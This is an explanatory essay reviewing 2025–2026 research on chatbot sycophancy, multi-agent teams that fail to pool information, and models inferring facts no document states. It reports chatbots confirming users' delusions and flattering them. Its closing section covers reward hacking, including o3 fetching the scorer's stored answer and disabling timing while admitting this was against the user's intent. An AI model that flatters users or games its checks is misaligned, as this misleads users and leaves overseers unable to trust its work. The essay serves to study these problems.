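In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

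| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or encourages false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told users that intelligence agencies were indeed stalking them, or that they were prophets. Users usually proposed these ideas, Claude agreed emphatically, and users built on its agreement. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of conversations about software.

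Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had occurred, approval fell below average if users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, often because they had come back to express regret, for instance after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Approval stayed above average if they had adopted a false belief. Users who don't realize they believe something false have no reason to complain about it, so ratings are least reliable for the users who are most deceived.

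These comparisons don't prove that users prefer being misled. People who want reassurance may rate any friendly conversation generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will favour. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the replies that the model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Anthropic's training signal was therefore less skewed than the raw ratings, but it did little to correct the problem.

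In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. New Claude models came out around June, but the rise continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of the sample.

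Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone from one week to the next. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. A Claude model may also overlook the same things as the Claude models it is grading.

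### What one conversation contains and what the company can add up

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, in one conversation | The user's messages, its own replies and any saved memories | The user's messages and its own replies |
| The company's dashboards and studies | Ratings, test scores, preferences between versions and how often users return | Ratings, and estimates of risk across many conversations |
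| Neither | What users would have done without the chatbot, and how they were months later | The same, including any regret that users never mentioned to Claude |

Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a model is trained on user ratings, its weights retain some information about what many past users liked, including how people respond to praise. The model has probably also learned from published articles that flattery can be harmful. Each conversation adds information about one user. But the weights don't normally change during a conversation, so a copy has no information about what other copies are telling other people that day.

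One conversation can be enough to identify a problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages in the logs it studied. Opus 4.5 could recognise severe cases from a transcript alone when researchers asked it to, but that doesn't show that the copy writing the replies recognised the danger at the time. A copy that did recognise its own flattery could infer that other copies flatter too, but it couldn't tell how many users were in a similar state.

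Anthropic can count severe cases of reality distortion, but its usual averages hide them because they are rare. Suppose 80% of ratings are normally positive, and every user in a severe case switches from thumbs up to thumbs down. Overall approval would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points, and an A/B test would need about two million ratings in each group to distinguish that drop from chance. But these users tend to press thumbs up, so even a test of that size would favor the version that causes more distortion. Anthropic also writes in its summary of the study that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

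Friends and relatives sometimes know what the ratings miss. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes families who read users' chatbot conversations afterwards and found that the users had taken ordinary supportive phrases as proof of their delusions. Unless somebody reports a family's concerns, they affect neither the ratings nor the next round of training.

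### Later evidence on what happens to users

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it, and they felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed.

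The sycophantic chatbot scored best of the three on the measure a company would normally collect. But its users reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral version did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. Still, it is direct evidence that approval can rise while something users care about gets slightly worse.

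When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more reassuring results. They gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had consulted the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. Users seem to have learned something from the advice while allowing for its bias.

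Conlon and Schwardmann also found that increasing the chatbot's sycophancy further made people enjoy it less and find it less useful. This is compatible with the 54.6% result because Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with neutrality, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with exaggerated sycophancy. Users may like roughly the amount that companies already supply. If so, training on ratings would hold sycophancy at that level rather than keep raising it.

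An average can also hide a minority of users who do badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them and who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. These users generally learn to discount what the chatbot tells them, but in some runs they still spiral into false beliefs.

There is little evidence over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users at two points in time and links sustained companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But among those who kept using the chatbots, heavier use at the first survey had almost no direct association with well-being at the second. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know whether the effects they found would grow or level off after three weeks.

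Companies can reduce sycophancy in chatbots. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated grader detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. When tested on continuing real relationship conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, or whether the improvement helped anyone's relationships.

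### Who knew that the ratings were misleading

In the GPT-4o case, the gap between approval and good advice was at least partly known. Expert testers had voiced unease before the launch, and anyone who asked one copy about a bad business idea could have seen the flattery. The cause was harder to find because it was a combination of several changes that had each passed their own tests. Nobody knew how many users were in trouble, because the evidence was spread across separate conversations that nobody was searching.

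The link between risky Claude conversations and high ratings was also distributed knowledge until Sharma and colleagues combined the records. Examining any one copy of Claude would not have revealed it, because a single conversation has at most a few ratings and nothing to compare them with. Individual copies may have internally represented the danger to their users without mentioning it, but the study did not look inside the models.

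In both cases, the long-run effects on users' lives were in the fourth state. Even a model with access to everything the company had, including all the transcripts, ratings and weights, would have had to guess what those effects were. Anthropic has suggested following up with people after Claude gives them guidance. That would supply some of the missing information, but finding out what the guidance changed would also require a comparison group like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used.

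## Teams of language models that fail to pool what they know

Copies of a chatbot in separate conversations cannot communicate, so researchers had to combine the evidence for them. Language models working as a team can message each other, so they could turn distributed knowledge into something at least one of them knows. In experiments they often fail to do so, even when they share a goal and the combined facts are easy to understand.

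### The hidden profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile task in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. A group must choose among several options. The facts known to every member favour a wrong one. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, which point to the right option once the group combines them. Members don't know in advance which of their facts the others lack.

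Human groups are poor at pooling what their members know. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups discussed shared facts far more than unique ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Chance explains part of this. Suppose each of four people has a 40% probability of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact they all know comes up 87% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact only one of them knows. If the answer depends on four facts of the second kind, all four come up less than 3% of the time.

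Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the task for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one version, four agents play the leaders of a village who must decide where to evacuate.

| Destination | Facts all four leaders have | Facts only one leader has |
|---|---|---|
| West City, over a bridge | Hotels are ready, with supplies | Leader 1: the river is just below the bridge. Leader 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
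| East Town, through a tunnel | The town offers shelter and volunteers | Leader 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Leader 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
| North Hill, by driveway or on foot | A school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the footpaths | None |

Together, these facts show that the bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is blocked, so the villagers should take the driveway to North Hill. Ruling out either of the other routes requires combining facts from two leaders. An inspector who examined only the first leader would learn the river level but not that a flood is coming. The right choice is distributed knowledge, as defined at the start.

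### Fifteen models on 65 tasks

Li and colleagues built a set of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's facts. The filter did not use teams' results after discussion, so it did not guarantee that teams would fail.

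They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, team members chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in a team, reaching 67.1%, compared with 98.1% when one agent had all the facts. Discussion made almost no difference to GPT-5-Nano. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well it did in a team, and the GPT-5 models did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

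Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat. Participants earned $1 for a right answer and another $1 if the whole group chose correctly.

| Share choosing correctly, three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts only, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Own facts only, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

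GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but it gained less from discussion. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people and about 31% for GPT-4.1.

Larger teams of GPT-4.1 generally gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in teams of three, 25.0 in teams of four and only 0.6 in teams of seven. The decline was uneven, with teams of six gaining more than teams of five, and most team sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks. Still, it is a bad sign for organisations that add agents to bring in more information.

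### Where the information got lost

Li and colleagues ran several more tests to find out whether the teams failed because their members never mentioned the decisive facts or because they mentioned them and then reasoned badly.

They first changed the instructions for GPT-4.1 agents on the three tasks that people had also done. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% that agents reached when they had all the facts. The agents still decided what to include, and the standard prompt asked them to keep each message to one or two sentences.

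In a stronger test, on 18 tasks, a program attached all of an agent's facts to its first message, so the agent could not withhold them. Another test added a "secretary" agent that summarised what the others had disclosed in each round. A third used a short two-stage procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted.

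| Accuracy on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forcing the agents to share every fact raised their accuracy almost to the level of a single agent with all the facts, without giving them any help with reasoning. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they were shared, and had failed mainly because they didn't share them.

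The secretary's results complicate this a little. The secretary helped Gemini-2.5-Flash a great deal, even though it can only repeat facts that someone has already disclosed, so teams of that model had apparently disclosed facts they didn't use.

The scores for ordinary discussion are also surprisingly low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks but only 17.3% on these 18, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The procedures may therefore bring smaller gains on other tasks than the table shows, although 98.2% is also far above 55.0%.

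Encouraging disagreement had less consistent effects. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Choosing who speaks next

Babu and colleagues tried managing the discussion as it went along. After each message in their system, Consilience, every agent rates how likely each option is. A controller uses these ratings and the transcript to assess how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new and whether the group is settling too early. It then has an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer a new fact, or it asks an agent that has said little to share its information.

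The best controller, which followed fixed rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench tasks across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, went from 43.1% to 100%. For 11 of the 12 models, the controller matched or beat a single agent with all the facts.

In these runs, the system also tested alternative next steps before choosing one, which takes extra computing. Without those tests, the rules averaged 84% across 15 models, so the rules seem to account for most of the gain. Removing the step that calls on quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any other step. However, the controller's prompts explicitly request relevant facts that nobody has shared, which hints to agents that such facts may exist, and HiddenBench's ordinary discussions don't include that hint.

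Babu and colleagues also tested 12 models on travel-planning tasks, where the best controller averaged 67%. Agents taking turns averaged 50%, and single agents with all the facts scored 37%. This result counts against the argument that a widely read model would notice a failing measure, because the single agents did poorly even with every fact in front of them. However, they had to answer without discussion, so the teams had more opportunity to work through the evidence.

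Training can also help. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), researchers trained three models to share relevant facts and request missing ones, and each model improved on all seven performance measures.

### When agents know that others have different facts

HiddenBench has limits as a guide to real organisations. The evacuation task has only 11 facts, and the agents don't know that their information differs. In a company, an agent in the sales department would normally expect the accounts department to have other files. The 15 models are also older than the best models of late 2026.

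Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told each agent that the others had private information and let it share one private finding per round. Discussion then produced large gains on HiddenBench. The study did not isolate the effect of telling agents this, but the result suggests that the original failure happens partly because agents have no reason to ask.

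The gains were less dependable on a task that Mansuri and colleagues designed themselves. Five agents choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The shared briefing has one finding for the better candidate and three for the weaker one. In the hardest version, each agent also has two private findings for the better candidate and one for the weaker. An agent on its own sees three findings for the better candidate and four for the weaker, so it picks the weaker one, but the team together has 11 for the better candidate and 8 for the weaker.

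Models that reason before answering tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that didn't. If all five agents do this in the first round, each discloses its single finding for the weaker candidate. Every agent then has three findings for the better candidate and eight for the weaker. The disclosures are honest, but they make the whole team more confident in the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason first, shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion.

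Mansuri and colleagues also worked out when a correct minority can win over a team. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, and then adopts that answer with probability a. Let γ be the rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to correct their answers, minus the rate at which it leads them astray. When almost everyone is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

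1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows only if this is more than 1, which means c must be below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the team can recover as long as agents suppress fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

The reasoning models suppressed fewer disagreements than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they still exceeded their limit. For all six models tested with reasoning both on and off, teams gained more from discussion when it was off. However, the formula leaves out the content of the evidence and underestimates how often teams recover once members share their private clues.

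### Contracts, company filings and tax records

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *TeamGym*, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. For each problem, they identified a small set of facts that were all necessary and together settled the answer. They then compared one model that had all the facts with a team whose members had one fact each.

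Across eight models, splitting the facts among team members lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in the original documents. Weak reasoning alone can't explain the first drop, because GPT-5.5 had solved every problem at least once when it had all the key facts.

Some of the loss came from how the teams communicated. With GPT-5.5, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate on two sets of legal problems from 55.3% to 78.6%. In finance problems where one member had nearly all the key facts, the coordinator often got only some of them because it asked narrow questions.

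But Park and colleagues also found that sharing more information can hurt a team's performance. In one set of tax problems, they gave background documents to team members who had none of the key facts. The team's success rate was 21.2% when the final decision maker read everyone's messages and 68.9% when the researchers deleted those members' messages, though the key facts were in the transcript both times. Forced disclosure works well when there are 11 facts, but an institution that circulated all its records could make the few that matter hard to find.

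*Silo-Bench* (2026) also reports 1,620 experiments in which agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to combine it. Its tasks require a team to carry out a computation together, whereas many HiddenBench facts only rule out an option. Where teams fail therefore seems to depend on how much work remains after they share the facts.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) found that agents can lose essential information when they report only their probabilities. The same loss occurred when someone averaged the probabilities of the ten systems that each had one weak clue.

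A team's answers can be a misleading measure of how well it has pooled its information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave teams healthcare and disaster-response problems in which one agent had misleading evidence. The teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but their reconstructions of the full set of facts scored 43.1%. Many questions didn't depend on the facts that were wrong.

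Even after Wan and colleagues removed the misleading evidence, splitting the facts between agents made the reconstructions about 34% worse, while correct answers fell by only 7% to 12%. A manager who checked only the answers would miss most of the damage until a later question depended on the missing facts.

### Pooling inside an institution

These results support an important part of the pessimistic argument. Capable models with a common goal can exchange messages and still fail to draw a conclusion that their combined facts establish. Someone who examined any one of the models might find only a river level or a single payment. Making each model better at reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, and in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments reasoning made it worse.

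The reply also gains support, because much of the loss is easy to fix. Two rounds of structured exchange, or a few rules about who speaks next, recovered most of the missing accuracy on HiddenBench. An institution that used such a procedure could find many gaps without reading any model's internals.

However, the agents in all these experiments start with a shared question and a way to talk to one another. The five clinics' schedulers have neither, and the two groups of mortgage analysts at UBS worked separately on different questions. Someone would first have to suspect that their records were relevant to the same problem. The agents also succeed or fail together, while rival companies may lose money by disclosing what they know. Asking each agent for its most relevant fact would work less well if some agents profited from keeping it private.

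## Models that work out a fact no document states

A team has to pool its facts because each member starts with only some of them. A single model that has been given all the facts could skip that step, and the reply about widely read models depends on the assumption that it would. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers spread clues to a fact over thousands of training examples without ever stating it, then asked the model for the fact.

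### Five hidden facts

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used harmless facts to test whether a developer could keep dangerous information from a model by deleting every document that states it. In the best-known task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (continued its training on a narrow set of new examples) on distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example identified City 50337 as Paris. They then asked the model which city it was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The distances were not in the prompt, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

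| Task | What each training example contained | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction from an unnamed city | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Often got the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The rule, such as x + 14 | Defined most simple rules, but struggled with those like 3x + 2 |
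| Parity | Whether several hidden 0s and 1s have an odd or even sum | The value of each variable | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |
| Mixture | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Better than guessing, but poor |

The parity task is the most like the five clinics. A typical example shows only that some group of variables has an odd sum, which doesn't determine the value of any one variable. The model still worked out the values, which required combining many examples.

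The failures followed no obvious pattern. GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never x + 5, for which it often answered x + 2 or x + 3. When the hidden city was Ankara, it tended to answer Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. They therefore used only very famous cities, so the 56% comes from answers the model was already likely to give. Similarly, a model trained mostly on text about hospitals treating their patients might attribute a shrinking waiting list to more operations.

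GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and it could tell biased coins from fair ones. But on the parity task, the smaller of two Llama 3 models was better at stating the hidden values.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the fragments into a prompt and asked the original GPT-3.5 the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and no better than guessing on Locations, Coins and Parity. This comparison favours training, because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of relevant examples and the prompted model could not reason in writing. Newer models can also pick up a hidden fact from a prompt. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler after reading about ten innocuous facts from his biography.

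The fine-tuned models predicted new examples more reliably than they stated the fact behind them. Someone with access to the models, commenting on Treutlein and colleagues' announcement of the paper, compared the two skills on inputs outside the models' training range and found a correlation of only about 0.16. A model's accurate forecasts of an institution's records are therefore weak evidence that it could explain what lies behind them.

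### Where the inferred fact sits

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which passes a vector, or long list of numbers, to the next. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B and added a task in which a model learns to make risky or safe choices. They found that fine-tuning a single layer mostly made that layer add one nearly constant vector. The best layer was the 2nd for the function 3x + 2, the 15th for Tokyo and the 22nd for risk. Training such a vector directly, with no other change to the model, worked about as well or better.

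Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, and that training only connects the new name to it. If they are right, a model should find a hidden fact more easily when the fact is of a familiar kind. People have written a great deal about officials who manipulate waiting lists, so a model would already have that concept. A failure with no precedent would require the model to build a new concept, and these experiments mostly don't test that.

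An inspector would have mixed success in finding the vector. In the model that learned to choose safely, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "lowering" in several languages. The vectors for cities and functions had no readable meaning. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors that had little in common, so an inspector who had found the fact in one model would still not know what to look for in the next.

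The result also depended on how the models were fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer at once, the models almost never identified the hidden city or function, probably because they had fitted the training examples too closely.

### Conclusions that need a chain of facts

Finding a city from its distances means combining many clues about one thing. Other conclusions need a chain, in which the model uses one fact to work out which other fact to look up. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on questions of this kind and required an immediate answer.

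| Model | Chains of two facts | Chains of three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than guessing on chains of four. Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, and Greenblatt expected scores to keep rising. It scored 60% when Greenblatt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more room to compute, and 46% without them.

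The type of fact also matters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that the best models could combine facts linked by a country about 80% of the time, but facts linked by a year only 5% of the time. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for small models trained from scratch, the training data needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain of facts.

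All of Greenblatt's questions used facts that models had learned in their original training. An institution's own facts would be new to the model, and new facts are harder to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, and the models correctly answered 0% of the questions that needed both. The models succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same document, or when they had learned one of the facts in their original training. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its files might therefore get a model that could recite both a reviewer's finding and a prospectus without connecting them.

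A model that can write out its reasoning avoids most of this difficulty, because it can recall one fact and then use it to look up the next. It may also have both documents in its prompt. But it still needs to be working on a question that makes both facts relevant.

### One answer from hundreds of documents

Several newer tests give models the documents themselves. *CorpusQA* (2026) uses collections of up to 10 million tokens and asks questions that can be answered only from the whole collection. The paper criticises earlier tests for assuming that a few passages contain the answer, so that a good search is nearly enough. *Realize What Matters* (2026) pairs CorpusQA with an older test, Loong, which separates the skills of locating, comparing, grouping and chaining evidence.

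Searching becomes unreliable when the evidence is spread this widely. If a search finds each relevant document 99% of the time, it finds all 300 of them only about 5% of the time. Missing three documents hardly affects an estimate of how many loans broke the lender's rules, but it could undermine a conclusion that depends on one particular letter.

*LongHarness* (2026) describes a system for collections of about 100 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. According to the paper, other systems have become better at gathering evidence but often leave the step from evidence to conclusion implicit. The paper's system keeps a provisional conclusion and a record of what evidence it still lacks, searches for it, and revises the conclusion as it finds more. This could help the model drafting the hospital's press release, but only after a user had given it a question.

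### What an institution would have to supply

These results would apply to a model inside an institution only if it had access to the relevant records, evidence that distinguishes a real gap between the measure and reality from noise, and some reason to draw the conclusion.

In the experiments, the models had easy access to the clues because the researchers built training sets that contained little else. Most of the text in real files is irrelevant, which can make the clues harder to use. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters had just begun to answer two-step questions about birth years without written reasoning, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Some of the most useful records may also be confidential. The investors who pooled loan documents before 2008 didn't need the reviewers' grades, but a model would need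 such records to find a gap that public documents don't reveal.

The coin task shows how much evidence a small gap can require. To decide between two possible rates, p and q, and be right 90% of the time, an observer needs roughly

n ≈ [1.28 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

independent observations. For coins that land heads 70% or 80% of the time, this gives 121, and Treutlein and colleagues calculated 122 by a more exact method. Now suppose the question is whether 70% or 71% of the people who leave a waiting list have had their operations. The answer is about 13,700 patients. A slow decline of one point a year could go unnoticed in a small hospital even if a model read every file.

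Models also draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, similarly fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers, and the models expressed matching views on unrelated subjects. These models picked up a pattern that no example stated, but old bird names are poor evidence of the current year. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, attribute correct inferences and invented facts to the same mechanism, which links ideas whether or not they are causally related. An institution whose model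 inferred gaps between a measure and reality this readily would need a way to check them.

The condition that is easiest to overlook is that the model needs a reason to form the conclusion. In the document tests, someone asks it a question. In the Locations task, nobody asks about the city during training, but identifying it as Paris makes every distance easier to predict, so the pressure to predict well gives the model a reason. A model in an institution might never be under that pressure.

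### When good prediction requires the truth

A model has to predict the next record, y, from everything it has read so far, h. Training rewards the model for distinguishing two histories, h₁ and h₂, only if P(y | h₁) and P(y | h₂) differ. If these probabilities are the same, as with the sensors in Christiano's story that report good news whatever happens, a perfect predictor can treat the histories alike.

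Suppose the hospital's manager wants the published list to fall by 400 every month, and staff remove however many names that takes. A model trained only to predict the count could then be right every time by subtracting 400 from the previous month's count, without representing whether anyone had an operation.

The situation changes if the model also has to predict emergency admissions. Last month 1,300 people left the list, 600 of them after an operation. Suppose 1% of treated patients and 5% of untreated ones are admitted as emergencies within a month. If all 1,300 had been treated, the hospital should expect 13 emergency admissions. With 700 untreated, it should expect 41. A model that predicted admissions well in both cases would have to carry some information about how many people had left without treatment.

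The model would need information about the removals only if their number varied. If staff removed 700 untreated people every month, the model could learn to expect 41 admissions without representing the cause. Mortgage records from the years of rising house prices had the same weakness.

A shortcut may also predict just as well. If staff removed most names in March to meet a yearly target, the model could learn that admissions rise in April. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show in theory how a learner able to represent the right rule can still settle on a simpler one that fits its training data. The simpler rule fails when conditions change, as they would at this hospital if the manager moved the removals to another month.

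Shortcuts are harder for a model to sustain when it has to predict many kinds of record. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The models saw the answers and a code number for each city, but never coordinates. Park could still read approximate coordinates out of most of the models' internals. Models trained on one kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Models trained on two or three kinds developed more similar arrangements, even when two such models had no kind of question in common.

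Park then taught a model that had learned all seven kinds of question about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about them through distances, it could answer other distance questions about them but could not use them in any other task. Learning about them through angles let it use them much more widely. A gap that opens after a model's main training might likewise affect only its forecasts of one statistic.

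A model may encode information without using it. *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how the visible space around a traveller changes in Manhattan and Paris. The model never received the name of either city, but a simple classifier could identify the city from the model's internals 89.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% from the raw images. The paper warns that this doesn't show any richer understanding of the two cities. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often encode a structure from their prompt but fail to apply it to a new task. Even leading reasoning models did not fully solve the problem.

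A classifier of this kind could still find a gap that the model never acts on. But researchers have to train the classifier on cases where they already know the truth, and an institution that relies on a proxy may have few of those.

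## Models that know their score is wrong

Programming tests give researchers many known cases of a measure failing. A model writes code to solve a problem, another program scores the code, and sometimes code that doesn't solve the problem gets a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking because the score is often the model's reward in training.

The score is the proxy and a working solution is the target. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) measures both. The proxy score is the share of tests that a solution passes in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes, and the true score is the share it passes in the complete version. In the paper's set of examples, a hack has a proxy score of at least 0.8 and a true score below 0.1. For instance, one hack for a list-sorting task returns an object that compares as equal to anything,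 so the test program accepts it in place of the sorted list.

This is the same kind of failure as shortening a hospital waiting list by striking off names, but it is much easier to check. Researchers can run the complete tests in seconds, whereas tracing 700 missing patients might take months. One model also creates the whole gap in one session, so the evidence isn't spread across several systems.

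### Asking a model about its own shortcut

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already calculated the right answer to check o3's against. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program for that answer, returned it, and switched off a function the scorer needed to time the code properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

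A question can lead a model to work out something it had not represented before, as with the model drafting the hospital's press release. But o3 had already labeled this route a "shortcut path" in a code comment, so it represented what the code was doing before METR asked. It is less certain that o3 had also represented the user's likely objection by then.

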